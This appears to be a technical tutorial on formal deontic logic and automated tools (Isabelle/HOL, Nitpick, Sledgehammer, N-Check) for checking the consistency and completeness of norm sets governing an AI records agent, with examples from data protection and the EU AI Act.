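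But the new operator has the opposite problem. If every way of reading the file is acceptable, then reading it and emailing it to a competitor is acceptable too. An access rule in this form is safe only if it describes the act narrowly enough to exclude every unacceptable version, and few company policies are that specific.

*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) is more cautious. It also uses two operators, but strong permissions must come from explicit norms or combinations of them, and the free choice principle holds for them only in a guarded form. For a norm checker, the simplest policy is to write a separate permission for each option. Some sentences with "or" don't give the agent a choice. For example, "The agent may phone or email the customer, as the customer prefers" contains two permissions, each conditional on the customer's preference.

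### Silence in a norm set

An act is weakly permitted if nothing in the norm set forbids it, and strongly permitted if some norm grants it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with regulations that allow people to keep cats or not to keep them, and don't mention bobcats. Keeping cats is strongly permitted, while keeping bobcats is only weakly permitted. Shi and van Benthem also call Pₛ strong permission, but Pₛ concerns whether every way of doing an act is acceptable, not whether a norm grants it.

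In SDL, exactly one of Pn and O¬n is true at any given world, so no single model can represent silence about n. A norm set is silent about n if it entails neither formula. N1, for example, entails nothing about breach notices. A checker can detect silence with two queries, one for each formula.

| Does O¬p follow? | Does Pp follow? | Status of p |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Forbidden |
| No | Yes | Strongly permitted |
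| No | No | Only weakly permitted, because the norms are silent |
| Yes | Yes | The norms contradict each other |

A program needs to check both whether O¬p follows and whether Pp follows, because the first check alone can't separate the second row from the third, and the second check alone can't separate the first from the third. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* proposes using preferences to represent the difference between the second and third rows inside a model. The regulations rank keeping a cat and not keeping one equally, but they don't compare keeping a bobcat with not keeping one.

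The company has to decide what the agent should do about acts in the third row. Access-control systems commonly refuse any request that no rule allows. This is a sensible default for an agent with many tools, since nobody can list every harmful use in advance, but it can stop the agent from fulfilling its duties. After a leak, the agent has to send a breach notice, and it may need to look up the customer's address first. Duties imply permissions, so the notice is allowed. The look-up is also allowed if the domain theory states that sending a notice requires an address. Without that fact, the default blocks the look-up, and the agent can't comply with N3.

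### Negative, static and dynamic permission

Input/output logic, which treats a norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement, can list the permissive norms separately from the obligations. Makinson and van der Torre use the two lists to define three kinds of permission. Given a condition, an act is:

- negatively permitted if the obligations don't forbid it;
- statically permitted if it follows from the obligations together with at most one explicit permission, treated for the moment as an obligation;
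- dynamically permitted if forbidding it under that condition would also forbid something that is statically permitted in some possible situation.

Negative permission is weak permission under another name, and static permission is a precise version of strong permission.

Suppose the records agent has one obligation, N1, and one explicit permission, which allows it to read a customer's record when a support ticket is open. Let t stand for "a ticket is open", r for "the agent reads the record" and y for "the customer is under 18". The obligation is (⊤, ¬d) and the permission is (t, r). We can ask about four acts, using the simplest input/output system:

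| Act and condition | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record when a ticket is open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the record of a customer under 18 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete the logs | Yes | No | No |
| Disclose the record | No | No | No |

The second row shows how the definitions differ. No norm forbids reading a young customer's record, so the act is negatively permitted. It isn't statically permitted, because the explicit permission applies only if a ticket is open, and the condition y doesn't specify whether one is. A ban on reading young customers' records, (y, ¬r), would also apply to those with open tickets, whose records the existing permission allows to be read. The company can't add the ban without forbidding something it has allowed, so reading the record is dynamically permitted.

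Makinson and van der Torre explain that static permission is useful to citizens and the authorities who judge their actions, while dynamic permission is useful to legislators. In a company, the agent and its auditors need the static answer, and whoever edits the norms needs the dynamic one. An editor can use the "Yes" in the second row to see that a proposed ban would conflict with an existing permission, but that "Yes" doesn't authorise the agent to read the record.

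### Rules for deriving permissions

These definitions describe which permissions hold, but a prover also needs rules for deriving them. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) obtains rules for static permission by adapting the rules for obligation. For example, the adapted aggregation rule combines an obligation and a permission into a permission. If the agent must log its work and may read a record, it may do both.

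No rule combines two permissions, because each static permission depends on at most one explicit permission. In the standard example, Alice may drink and she may drive, but she may not drink and drive.

Olszewski and colleagues then ask whether the adapted rules are complete, meaning that they can derive every static permission the definition allows. They show that the rules are complete if every derivation in the underlying system can be rewritten to use each premise only once. This condition matters because a derivation that used the same explicit permission twice would have two branches ending in permissions, and no rule could join them. They prove that derivations can be rewritten this way in seven of the sixteen systems they survey. Makinson and van der Torre had already proved it for three of these, including the simplest, which we used for the table. In some of the remaining systems,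 reasoning by cases appears to require using a premise twice, though other rules might still be complete for those systems.

Olszewski and colleagues also have rules for weak permission, but no proof that the rules are complete. An act is weakly permitted if it is not prohibited, so establishing weak permission means showing that the prohibition cannot be derived. A stronger logic derives more prohibitions and so leaves fewer weak permissions, but it also derives more strong permissions from the explicit ones.

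Some derived permissions may be unwelcome. If an agent may export a record and remove the customer's name, it doesn't follow that the agent may export the record with the name in it. Yet in SDL, P(export) follows from P(export ∧ remove name), as it does in input/output systems with inheritance. Olszewski and colleagues give the example of two drugs, the first of which is safe only when taken with the second. They recommend dropping inheritance for permissions whose parts can't be separated. If a system keeps inheritance, the company should explicitly ban exporting names.

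### Checking permissions for consistency

For SDL norms without conditions or nested operators, we can check consistency with ordinary propositional logic:

1. Collect what the obligations and prohibitions require, taking p from Op and ¬p from Fp. Add the definitions in the domain theory, and test whether all of this can be true together.
2. For each permission Pq, repeat the test with q added, leaving out the contents of all other permissions.

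The norm set is consistent exactly when every test succeeds. If every test succeeds, each one produces a possible situation, and we can build a model with these situations as its ideal worlds. Conversely, any model of the norms has at least one ideal world by axiom D, so the first test succeeds. For each permission, the model also has an ideal world in which the permission's content is true, so that permission's test succeeds. We test permissions separately because their contents can be true in different ideal worlds. A norm set with 50 permissions needs 51 small tests.

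Suppose the records agent has two tools, one for consulting the customer database (c) and one for browsing the web (w). The company allows each but forbids using both in the same session, because a malicious web page might trick the agent into revealing customer data. The norms are Pc, Pw and F(c ∧ w).

| Statements tested together | Result |
|---|---|
| ¬(c ∧ w) | Satisfiable |
| ¬(c ∧ w), c | Satisfiable if the agent doesn't browse |
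| ¬(c ∧ w), w | Satisfiable if the agent doesn't use the database |
| ¬(c ∧ w), c, w | Unsatisfiable |

The first three rows are the check, and the norms pass. In the last row, we add all the permitted contents at once, and the test fails. This failure only means that the agent can't use both permissions in one session, which is what the company intended.

Olszewski and colleagues trace the idea of testing permissions one at a time to von Wright, and report an objection by Jörg Hansen. He argues that permissions should count together as long as they are jointly consistent. Someone who may drink and may take a taxi can presumably do both, and a set of norms that permits each but forbids the combination may contain a mistake that testing the permissions individually would miss. The company can avoid the problem by writing P(c ∧ w) whenever it wants to allow a combination, since the check then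 covers that combination. A checker could also list the permissions that can't be used together, as a warning rather than an error.

With conditional norms, the result again depends on which circumstances we assume. Suppose the agent must send a notice if it has disclosed a record, and may withhold the notice if the police have asked it to wait. These norms conflict only when we assume both a disclosure and a police request. Olszewski and colleagues distinguish consistency under each condition the norms mention, taken separately, from consistency under every possible condition, and only the second test finds this conflict. A checker should at least try the combinations of conditions that could realistically occur.

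### Contradiction or exception

The company presumably meant the police permission as an exception to the duty, but SDL has no exceptions. Asserting both On and P¬n at the same world is a contradiction.

System E allows exceptions, so the norms are consistent if we write them as O(n/d) and P(¬n/d ∧ h), where h means that the police have asked the company to wait. If the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of worlds, the two norms also imply O(¬h/d), which means that, given a disclosure, it ought to be that the police have not asked the company to wait. This only means that the duty to notify assumes the normal case, but the formula will confuse anyone who reads it as an instruction.

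Olszewski and colleagues build exceptions into the definition of obligation. An act is obligatory with exceptions if the obligations require it and its opposite is not statically permitted. In their example, a parking ban is combined with a permission to park at weekends, and the ban still applies on Mondays. Weak permission could not create such exceptions, because the opposite of a required act is never weakly permitted.

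The result depends heavily on the underlying logic. In the simplest input/output system, treating the police permission as an obligation after a leak produces both n and ¬n, a contradiction from which everything follows (explosion). Every act is then statically permitted, so the police request cancels all the agent's duties, including its duty not to disclose records. Systems with a built-in consistency check and no inheritance avoid this, but there a ban on disclosure no longer implies a ban on emailing records to outsiders. *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (Stolpe, 2010) prevents the explosion by giving explicit permissions priority and cutting back the obligations to make room for them, using a method from the theory of belief change.

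Letting permissions override obligations makes some mistakes harder to find. Olszewski and colleagues prove that, under their definition, adding permissions never makes a consistent norm set inconsistent. If someone carelessly adds "the agent may disclose customer records", the permission cancels N1 and the checker reports no conflict. It is safer to treat a permission as an exception only if it covers some, but not all, of the cases under the ban. If it covers all of them, the ban would have no effect, and someone should decide which of the two norms to keep. As with priorities, the checker should list the exceptions it accepts.

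### Permission to ensure and permission to admit

A permission can also be ambiguous when the outcome depends on other people. Suppose the company tells the agent that it may store records anywhere, as long as they stay private. An encrypted disk keeps them private whatever anyone else does, but a folder shared with contractors does so only if no contractor passes them on. The policy might allow both places or only the encrypted disk.

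Shi distinguishes the two readings. An action ensures an outcome if the outcome occurs no matter what the other agents do, and admits it if the outcome remains possible. In Shi's example, a new factory may pollute a river as long as the fish survive. Another factory upstream can release up to 60 grams of the same pollutant a day, and a total above 100 grams kills the fish. Releasing 40 grams ensures that the fish survive. Releasing 60 grams only admits their survival, since the fish die if the other factory releases more than 40.

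Combining the two readings with "some" and "every" gives four kinds of permission:

| | Ensures the outcome | Admits the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some permitted action | There is a permitted action that guarantees it | There is a permitted action that leaves it possible |
| Every such action is permitted | The agent may do anything that guarantees it | The agent may do anything that leaves it possible |

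If a contract requires the new factory to release at least 30 grams, the factory still has a permitted action that ensures that the fish survive, such as releasing 35 grams. If the contract requires at least 50 grams, the factory has permitted actions that admit the fish's survival, meaning they leave it possible, but none that ensure it.

Shi proves that none of the four kinds of permission can be defined using the other three. For each kind, Shi constructs a system of states and actions in which a formula with that operator is true at a set of states that no formula without it can pick out. The four are independent even though "admits" and "ensures" are interdefinable on their own, since an action admits an outcome exactly when it doesn't ensure the opposite. Denying that some permitted action admits privacy gives "every permitted action ensures a loss of privacy", which is a claim about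 all permitted actions, whereas the second row of the table is about all actions that ensure or admit something.

The result requires either at least two agents or actions with uncertain effects. With a single agent and predictable effects, ensuring and admitting are the same, and only the difference between "some" and "every" remains. An AI agent that shares files with people rarely works under those conditions, so a norm language with a single operator P can't express all four permissions. The company would have to choose a reading for each norm. For the storage rule, the reading should be permission to do anything that ensures privacy.

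Even this permission doesn't forbid the shared folder, because it allows every action that ensures privacy but doesn't prohibit the others. Shi, however, interprets the corresponding regulation as a ban on releasing more than 40 grams. To exclude the folder, the company needs an explicit prohibition or a default that denies any action no norm permits. Shi's logic also covers only single steps. It can't express a permission to export one record a day, because whether the agent may export a record in the afternoon depends on what it did in the morning.

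## Search for models and counterexamples with a proof assistant

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in deontic logic, but a user can add one in a few dozen lines. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which we can define functions, pass them to other functions and quantify over them, so we can write the truth conditions of O directly. We can then apply Isabelle's general-purpose provers and model finders to norms without modifying these tools.

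### From truth conditions to functions

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, so we can represent it as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. The function for d returns true at the worlds where the agent discloses a record. O takes one such function and returns another. In SDL, with `R w v` for "v is ideal relative to w", its definition fits on one line:

```
O p ≡ λw. ∀v. R w v ⟶ p v
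```

The sign λw introduces a function whose input is w, and the rest is the usual truth condition for O. K, D and Necessitation become provable once the user adds the axiom that every world has an ideal.

System E needs a ranking in place of R. The following lines set it up for the records agent. They simplify the encoding by Benzmüller and colleagues, which takes about 30 lines.

```
typedecl i                          (* worlds *)
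type_synonym σ = "i ⇒ bool"         (* statements *)
consts aw :: i                      (* the actual world *)
       r :: "i ⇒ i ⇒ bool"          (* at least as good as *)
       d :: σ  n :: σ  e :: σ       (* disclose, notify, email *)

abbreviation always :: σ where "always ≡ λw. True"
abbreviation neg :: "σ ⇒ σ" where "neg p ≡ λw. ¬ p w"
abbreviation best :: "σ ⇒ σ" where
  "best p ≡ λv. p v ∧ (∀x. p x ⟶ r v x)"
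abbreviation Ob :: "σ ⇒ σ ⇒ σ" where
  "Ob q p ≡ λw. ∀v. best p v ⟶ q v"
```

The function `best p` picks out the best p-worlds under the opt rule, and `Ob q p` stands for O(q/p).

Logicians call this technique a shallow embedding, because each deontic formula is a formula of HOL. A deep embedding instead represents deontic formulas as data structures and computes their truth values recursively. Proofs about such structures typically need induction, which makes them hard to automate.

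### Three queries about the records agent

The norms and the domain theory now become axioms. The letter e again means that the agent emails a record to an outsider.

```
axiomatization where
  Best: "∀p. (∃x. p x) ⟶ (∃x. best p x)" and
  Def:  "∀w. e w ⟶ d w" and
  N1:   "∀w. Ob (neg d) always w" and
  N2:   "∀w. Ob (neg n) (neg d) w" and
  N3:   "∀w. Ob n d w"
```

`Def` makes emailing a record to an outsider a kind of disclosure in every world. `Best` ensures that every condition that can arise has a best world. Without it, any norm for a condition with no best world would hold trivially.

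We can put three queries to Isabelle:

```
lemma "d aw"  nitpick [satisfy, user_axioms] oops
lemma "∀w. Ob n e w"  nitpick [user_axioms] oops
lemma "∀w. Ob (neg e) always w"  sledgehammer
```

The first uses the model finder Nitpick to search for a structure in which all the axioms are true and the agent has disclosed a record. (The option `user_axioms` makes Nitpick take our axioms into account, and `oops` abandons the lemma without a proof.) The smallest such structure has two worlds. In the actual world, the agent discloses a record and sends a notice. In the other, which ranks higher, it does neither. The norms are therefore consistent even after a leak.

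The second query tests a safeguard that the company might take for granted. If the agent emails a record to an outsider, must it notify the customer? Emailing is a disclosure and N3 requires a notice after a disclosure, so the answer seems obvious. But without the option `satisfy`, Nitpick looks for a structure in which the claim is false, and there is one with three worlds:

| World | d (discloses) | e (emails to an outsider) | n (sends a notice) | Rank |
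|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | false | false | false | best |
| v | true | false | true | middle |
| w | true | true | false | worst |

N3 is true because v, the better of the two worlds with a disclosure, contains a notice. The only world with an email is w, where the agent sends no notice, so O(n/e) is false. System E allows exceptions, and the axioms don't prevent emailed disclosures from being one. The company should add O(n/e) as a separate norm.

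The third query tests whether the agent is forbidden to email records to outsiders. This does follow from N1 by inheritance, since `Def` makes every such email a disclosure. A ban on disclosure therefore extends to every kind of disclosure, but a duty triggered by a disclosure does not, a difference few people would notice by reading the norms.

### How Nitpick searches

Jasmin Blanchette and Tobias Nipkow presented Nitpick in 2010. It first fixes the number of objects in each basic type. In our example the only basic type is the type of worlds, so Nitpick can try one world, then two, and so on up to a limit the user can change. If the norms also involve customers or files, it has to fix the number of those too.

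For a fixed size, Nitpick translates the axioms and the query into a logic of relations and passes them to the program Kodkod. In this logic, d is a table with one column and r is a table with two. Kodkod gives each possible table entry a true/false variable, so with three worlds, d, n and e have three variables each and r has nine. "For all worlds" becomes a long "and", and "there is a world" becomes a long "or". `Best` quantifies over statements, but three worlds allow only eight of them. The result is a large formula of propositional logic, and a satisfiability solver looks for an assignment that makes it true. Nitpick translates any solution back into worlds and functions. If there is no solution, it moves on to the next size.

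The three-world example has 18 variables and three choices for the actual world, which gives 786,432 candidate structures. A satisfiability solver rules out whole groups of candidates at a time instead of trying them one by one, so such searches often finish in seconds.

The result can take several forms:

- A genuine model or countermodel satisfies everything the user asked for.
- A quasi-genuine one is correct unless it conflicts with an axiom that Nitpick left out, or the user chose an unsafe option.
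- A potentially spurious one depends on an approximation and may not be real. This can happen when a norm counts hours with the natural numbers, because Nitpick has to replace an infinite type with a finite part of it.
- No result means that Nitpick found nothing at the sizes it tried or ran out of time, which does not prove that nothing exists.

Even a genuine countermodel can be hard to read. Nitpick prints d in our first model as `d = (λx. _)(i1 := True, i2 := False)` and lists a relation pair by pair. *Visualizing Kripke Models in LogiKEy* (Pasetto and Benzmüller, 2025) gives an example with six worlds in which only six of the relation's 36 entries are true. Their tool extracts the worlds, the facts at each and the true pairs, then draws a graph with arrows and a mark on the actual world. They expect it to help lawyers and students, but they demonstrate it only on SDL and don't test it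 with users.

Their demonstration also shows the need to choose queries carefully. For each of the four SDL versions of Chisholm's example, they ask whether the first three sentences imply that Jones stays at home, and Nitpick finds a countermodel. In the version that follows Chisholm's wording, the countermodel has a single world. But the first three sentences of that version imply that Jones goes, so every model of them is a countermodel, and the query can't show that they contradict the fourth.

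### How Sledgehammer finds proofs

Sledgehammer searches for proofs rather than counterexamples. It selects axioms and earlier theorems that seem relevant to a claim, translates them into the input formats of several external provers, and runs the provers in parallel. Some are general-purpose theorem provers and others are SMT solvers, which combine satisfiability solving with special methods for areas such as arithmetic. When one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer uses the facts in its proof to suggest a short proof that Isabelle can carry out itself, so a bug in an external prover can't produce a false theorem.

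If the axioms contradict each other, `lemma False sledgehammer` may find a proof, and the list of facts used in it can help locate norms that can't all hold together. The list may not be the shortest possible, so some of the norms on it may not contribute to the contradiction.

Contradictory axioms make every claim provable, so it is best to run Nitpick first and to trust Sledgehammer's proofs only once Nitpick has found a model of the axioms.

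### LogiKEy and its layers

Benzmüller and colleagues turned this way of working into a general method called LogiKEy. It has three layers:

1. The logic layer contains embeddings of deontic logics and combinations of them. Here it is the definition of `Ob`.
2. The domain layer contains the norms and the facts they presuppose, such as N1 to N3 and `Def`.
3. The application layer uses the norms to govern a system, for example by checking each action the records agent proposes.

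Each layer imports the one below it, and a problem in a higher layer can require changes to a lower one. If the company's norms turned out to need duties for particular agents, the team would extend the logic in the first layer. In LogiKEy this means editing definitions, whereas most tools for normative reasoning are tied to one logic, so the same change would require new software. The published case studies cover the first two layers, and Benzmüller and colleagues leave deployment in cars or smart homes to later research.

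LogiKEy requires every embedding to be faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. If an embedding is not faithful, the results from Nitpick and Sledgehammer apply to a different logic. Isabelle accepts many mistaken definitions without reporting an error. For example, writing `r x v` instead of `r v x` in the definition of `best` would select the worst worlds instead of the best.

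Benzmüller and his co-workers proved faithfulness for system E by hand, matching its ranked structures with those of HOL. A proof on paper can't exclude typos in the code, so LogiKEy also calls for tests in which provers derive the logic's axioms from the definitions and model finders refute principles that the logic is meant to reject. Neither the proof nor the tests show that N1 to N3 capture what the company meant.

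### Data protection in two logics

The LogiKEy data-protection case applies the three norms from the General Data Protection Regulation and a customer agreement to specific people and items of data. Under a background rule, all data belonging to Europeans is protected. Peter is a European, and someone has unlawfully processed an item of data that belongs to him.

As we saw, these norms and the violation are contradictory in SDL, so Nitpick found no model. Provers derived a duty to erase Peter's data, a duty to keep it and a duty to kill a person called Mary. The contradiction is Chisholm's paradox again, and its source can be found automatically from the facts used in the first two proofs. The duty to erase follows from the norm on unlawful processing and the violation, and the duty to keep follows from the other two norms alone.

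Benzmüller and colleagues then rewrote the norms as conditional obligations in system E and repeated the queries. Nitpick found a model, the provers ran out of time trying to derive a contradiction, and Nitpick produced a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. The first model shows that the norms are consistent, but it could satisfy them trivially, because the encoding doesn't guarantee that best worlds exist. The countermodel is better evidence because a structure in which killing Mary is not obligatory must have at least one best world overall, and there the duty to process data lawfully is not vacuous.

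### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

*Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg (Lawniczak, 2025), applied the same tools to the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act. The main example is the list of banned practices in points (a) to (c) of Article 5(1), written in SDL. Under point (a), an AI system ought to be prohibited if it uses subliminal techniques, is meant to distort behaviour, and causes or may cause harm. Separate definitions state, for instance, that physical harm is harm.

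Lawniczak describes an imaginary AI system that uses a subliminal technique, can cause physical harm and is intended to distort behaviour. From these facts, Sledgehammer proved that the system ought to be prohibited. Without the one about purpose, Nitpick found a countermodel to this conclusion with one world and one AI system. Both results agree with the text of the Act.

The thesis also reports that Nitpick confirmed the consistency of the encoding, but the check it prints does not establish this. The norms in the file are abbreviations, which only name formulas, and the query is for a model of the statement `True`. Nitpick therefore did not have to make any norm true, and the model it returned contains only a relation between two worlds. The norms are still consistent, because the countermodel from the previous test had to make all of them true. A user who stores norms as abbreviations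 needs to include them in the query.

Another passage of Article 5 bans real-time biometric identification by law enforcement in public places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of several listed objectives. Lawniczak splits this passage into two rules. Under the first, a system that has a listed purpose but is not strictly necessary for it ought to be prohibited. Under the second, a system that has a listed purpose and is strictly necessary for it need not be prohibited, and ought to count as high-risk. The test case was a system for targeted searches. Sledgehammer proved the prohibition when the system was not strictly necessary, and Nitpick refuted it when the system was strictly necessary.

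Two further test cases would have exposed faults in these rules. If the police use a system for a purpose not on the list, neither rule applies, although the Act's general ban does. If a system has two listed purposes and is strictly necessary for only one of them, the rules together imply both that it ought to be prohibited and that it need not be. This contradiction appears only when the checker assumes that such a system exists.

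Lawniczak also encoded a contrary-to-duty norm from Article 16, on informing the authorities about high-risk systems that break the rules. In SDL, the norms combined with a violation were contradictory, so Sledgehammer proved that the AI system ought to kill everyone. In Carmo and Jones's logic, the same formulas had a model, the duty to inform the authorities was provable, and Nitpick reported a quasi-genuine counterexample to an obligation to kill everyone.

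This result is less reassuring than it looks, because Lawniczak's query covered only the unconditional obligation Ok and could not detect conditional ones. The embedding includes conditions 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e), from which Kjos-Hanssen derived unrelated duties after a violation. His argument gives O(k/v), which means that if the AI system breaks the rules (v), it ought to kill everyone (k), as long as the two can happen together.

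### Which inferences a ranking supports

Whether a conclusion follows in a conditional logic can depend on the properties of the ranking. Logicians used to work out these connections by hand. Parent and Benzmüller wanted to know how much of the work a computer could do. Their code is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle developments, as Parent and Benzmüller (2026), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, describe. The axioms of system E turned out to need no assumptions about the ranking. Four stronger principles do:

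| Principle | In words | Sufficient under the opt rule | Sufficient under the max rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p is possible, O(q/p) implies P(q/p) | Duties under a possible condition don't conflict | Limitedness | Limitedness |
| O(q/p) and O(s/p) imply O(s/p ∧ q) | Fulfilling one duty leaves the others in place | Smoothness | Smoothness |
| O(s/p ∨ q) implies O(s/p) or O(s/q) | A duty that "p or q" triggers is triggered by p or by q | Interval order | Interval order |
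| P(q/p) and O(s/p) imply O(s/p ∧ q) | Using a permission leaves duties in place | Transitivity | Transitivity and totality |

Limitedness is our axiom `Best`, adapted to the rule in use. Smoothness requires every p-world to be either best or worse than some best p-world. A ranking is total if every two worlds are comparable. An interval order is also total, but several differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that matters.

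The last principle is relevant to the emailed records. If, given a leak, the leak is permitted to be an email, then O(n/d) and a transitive ranking imply O(n/e). The ranking in the three-world countermodel is transitive, but the permission does not hold because the best leak there is not an email.

Sledgehammer could prove each step from a property to its principle. The library lists the reverse steps as failing and gives small countermodels from Nitpick, but these countermodels refute only the formulas as typed, and a missing "for all" can change the result. The query for limitedness, for example, assumes the first principle for one particular p and q, and asks whether every possible condition has a best world. Nitpick can refute this by choosing a p for which the principle holds while some other possible condition has no best world. If we assume the principle for all p and q, the reverse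 step holds, because a possible condition p without a best world would make both O(q/p) and O(¬q/p) true, which the principle excludes.

Parent and Benzmüller also compared what happens when duties conflict. Under the max rule, Sledgehammer proved that O(q/p) and O(¬q/p) together make everything obligatory given p, if p is possible. Under a rule due to David Lewis, Nitpick found a two-world countermodel to the same claim. Lewis's rule makes O(q/p) true if p and q both hold in some world, and no world where p holds without q is at least as good as that one. The rule can therefore represent unresolved conflicts, but unless the ranking is transitive and total, some ways of combining duties that system E allows can fail.

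### The repugnant conclusion

The same library contains an argument from population ethics, Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. Population A consists of people with very good lives. A+ has the same people plus others whose lives are less good but still worth living. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level below A's but above the average of A+. Many people judge that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. Giving up the last judgement and repeating the step leads towards the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than A.

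Parent and Benzmüller express "A is at least as good as B" as P(A/A ∨ B), and "A is better than B" by adding O(¬B/A ∨ B). They then ask whether the three judgements are consistent under different assumptions about the ranking of worlds:

| Assumption about the ranking | Opt rule | Max rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model with 3 worlds | Model with 3 worlds |
| No circles of "strictly better" | Model with 3 worlds | Model with 3 worlds |
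| "Strictly better" is transitive | Model with 4 worlds | Infinite models only |
| "At least as good" is transitive | Contradiction | Infinite models only |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction |

A well-known response to the paradox is to deny that "better than" is transitive. The table suggests that weakening transitivity is enough, at least under the opt rule, where "strictly better" can stay transitive between worlds. The calculation can't show that this weaker assumption is right for comparing populations, and Parent and Benzmüller leave philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

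The infinite models in the right-hand column also matter for norm checking. With a transitive ranking and the max rule, Nitpick found no model. Provers ruled out models with up to seven worlds but were too slow for larger ones. No tool proved that every model must be infinite, so Parent and Benzmüller proved it by hand. Their result also answered an open question about the max rule by showing that some formulas have models with transitive rankings, but only infinite ones. A company that adopted the max rule and a transitive ranking could therefore write a consistent norm set for which Nitpick would never find a model.

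## Check rules with triggers and deadlines, and repair them

In the formulas we gave to Isabelle, each deadline is just part of what a letter stands for. Two departments can agree on what an agent must do and still set time limits that no agent could meet. To find such faults, a checker has to represent times explicitly, which the tools for SLEEC rules do with traces.

### When a trace fulfils a rule

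A trace is a finite sequence of states. Each state has a time, the events that happen at that time, and a value for every measure. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define when a trace fulfils a rule:

- The response "e within t" succeeds if e happens at the moment of the trigger or at most t later.
- The response "not e within t" succeeds if e happens at no moment in that period.
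- A response with a fallback succeeds if its first part does, or if the fallback succeeds, counting from the moment the first deadline passes.
- A trace fulfils a rule if the response succeeds every time the trigger event happens while the rule's condition is true.

The accepted traces of a rule set are those that fulfil every rule in it. For the records agent's rule about breach notices, the definition gives these results:

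| Trace | Does it fulfil the rule? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure at hour 0, notice at hour 70 | Yes |
| Disclosure at hour 0, no notice, officer alerted at hour 73 | Yes, through the fallback |
| Disclosure at hour 0 during a police hold, then nothing | Yes, because the defeater applies |
| No disclosure at all | Yes, because nothing triggers the rule |
| Disclosure at hour 0, then nothing | No |

The second row has an awkward consequence if the legal department adds a rule that forbids any notice for 100 hours after a disclosure. The agent can then never notify a customer on time, but the two rules don't conflict, because the agent can alert the privacy officer after every disclosure instead. The trace definition counts either a timely notice or the fallback alert as compliance, whereas deontic logic would treat the missed notice as a violation and the fallback as a contrary-to-duty norm.

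### Five faults

Feng and colleagues call their method N-Check. It searches a rule set for five faults:

- A rule has a vacuous conflict if no accepted trace triggers it.
- A rule has a situational conflict if some course of events, in which the agent has not yet broken any rule, triggers it and leaves no way to continue without breaking one.
- A rule is redundant if the other rules already exclude every trace that breaks it.
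- A rule set is too restrictive if no accepted trace contains some behaviour the company wants.
- A rule set is insufficient if some accepted trace contains a behaviour the company wants to prevent.

For the last two, someone has to write down the wanted or unwanted behaviour as a "fact", such as `exists DiscloseRecord while SendNotice within 72 hours`. A trace satisfies this fact if it contains at least one disclosure followed by a notice within 72 hours. No accepted trace satisfies it once the legal department's ban is in place, so the restrictiveness check finds the problem that the conflict checks missed because of the fallback.

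Feng and colleagues illustrate vacuous conflict with a robot that helps people dress. Two of their rules (the names are ours) are:

```
Open   when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
       unless underDressed
Wait   when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

A plain consistency test checks whether any trace fulfils both rules. The pair passes, because a trace in which nobody asks for the curtain to be opened fulfils both. The test for a vacuous conflict also assumes that Open is triggered, so at some moment a user who is not underdressed makes a request. Open then requires the curtain to open by minute 30, but Wait requires it to stay closed until after minute 40, so no trace with such a request fulfils both rules.

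We saw the same pattern in SDL, where N1 to N3 were consistent only because they implied that the agent never leaks a record. Here the rules imply that no dressed user ever asks for the curtain to be opened. The robot can't control that, so it will break a rule the first time a dressed user asks. Wait has no vacuous conflict, because a request from an underdressed user triggers it without triggering Open.

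A single rule can also have a vacuous conflict. To prevent duplicate messages, the company might write "when SendNotice then not SendNotice within 24 hours". The forbidden period includes the moment of the trigger, so every notice immediately breaks the rule. To fix this, the company would have to give repeat notices a separate event name.

### Redundancy and the 20-minute limit

Suppose the robot's rules include Open and these two, but not Wait:

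```
Signal  when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain
        unless underDressed
Follow  when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
```

Signal has no time limit, so the robot must give the signal at the moment of the request. Follow then requires it to open the curtain within 20 minutes, which also satisfies the 30-minute limit in Open, so Open is redundant. If we change the limit in Follow to 40 minutes, Open is no longer redundant, because the robot could signal at minute 0 and open the curtain at minute 35. That would fulfil Signal and Follow but break Open.

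If a team deletes Open because of the first result, the 30-minute guarantee would depend on the 20-minute limit in Follow. A colleague who later relaxed that limit to 40 minutes would remove the guarantee without breaking any rule or creating a conflict between rules.

### Four of the faults as satisfiability problems

N-Check translates rules and facts into first-order logic with relational objects, or FOL*. In this logic "all" and "some" range only over objects that belong to a class and have numerical attributes. Each kind of event becomes a class whose objects have a time, and another class holds the measurements. Open, Wait and the trigger of Open become:

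- Open: for every request a, if there is a measurement m with m.time = a.time and m.underDressed false, then there is an opening b with a.time ≤ b.time ≤ a.time + 30.
- Wait: for every request a, there is no opening b with a.time ≤ b.time ≤ a.time + 40.
- Trigger: there are a request a and a measurement m with m.time = a.time and m.underDressed false.

An extra axiom rules out two different measurements for the same moment. Without it, a solver could count the user as dressed under one rule and underdressed under another.

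A satisfiability checker called LEGOS then decides whether the formulas can be true together. Four of the five faults need only one such query each:

| Possible fault | Formulas to combine | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict of a rule | All the rules and the rule's trigger | Unsatisfiable |
| Redundancy of a rule | The other rules and a violation of this one | Unsatisfiable |
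| Restrictiveness | All the rules and the wanted behaviour | Unsatisfiable |
| Insufficiency | All the rules and the unwanted behaviour | Satisfiable |

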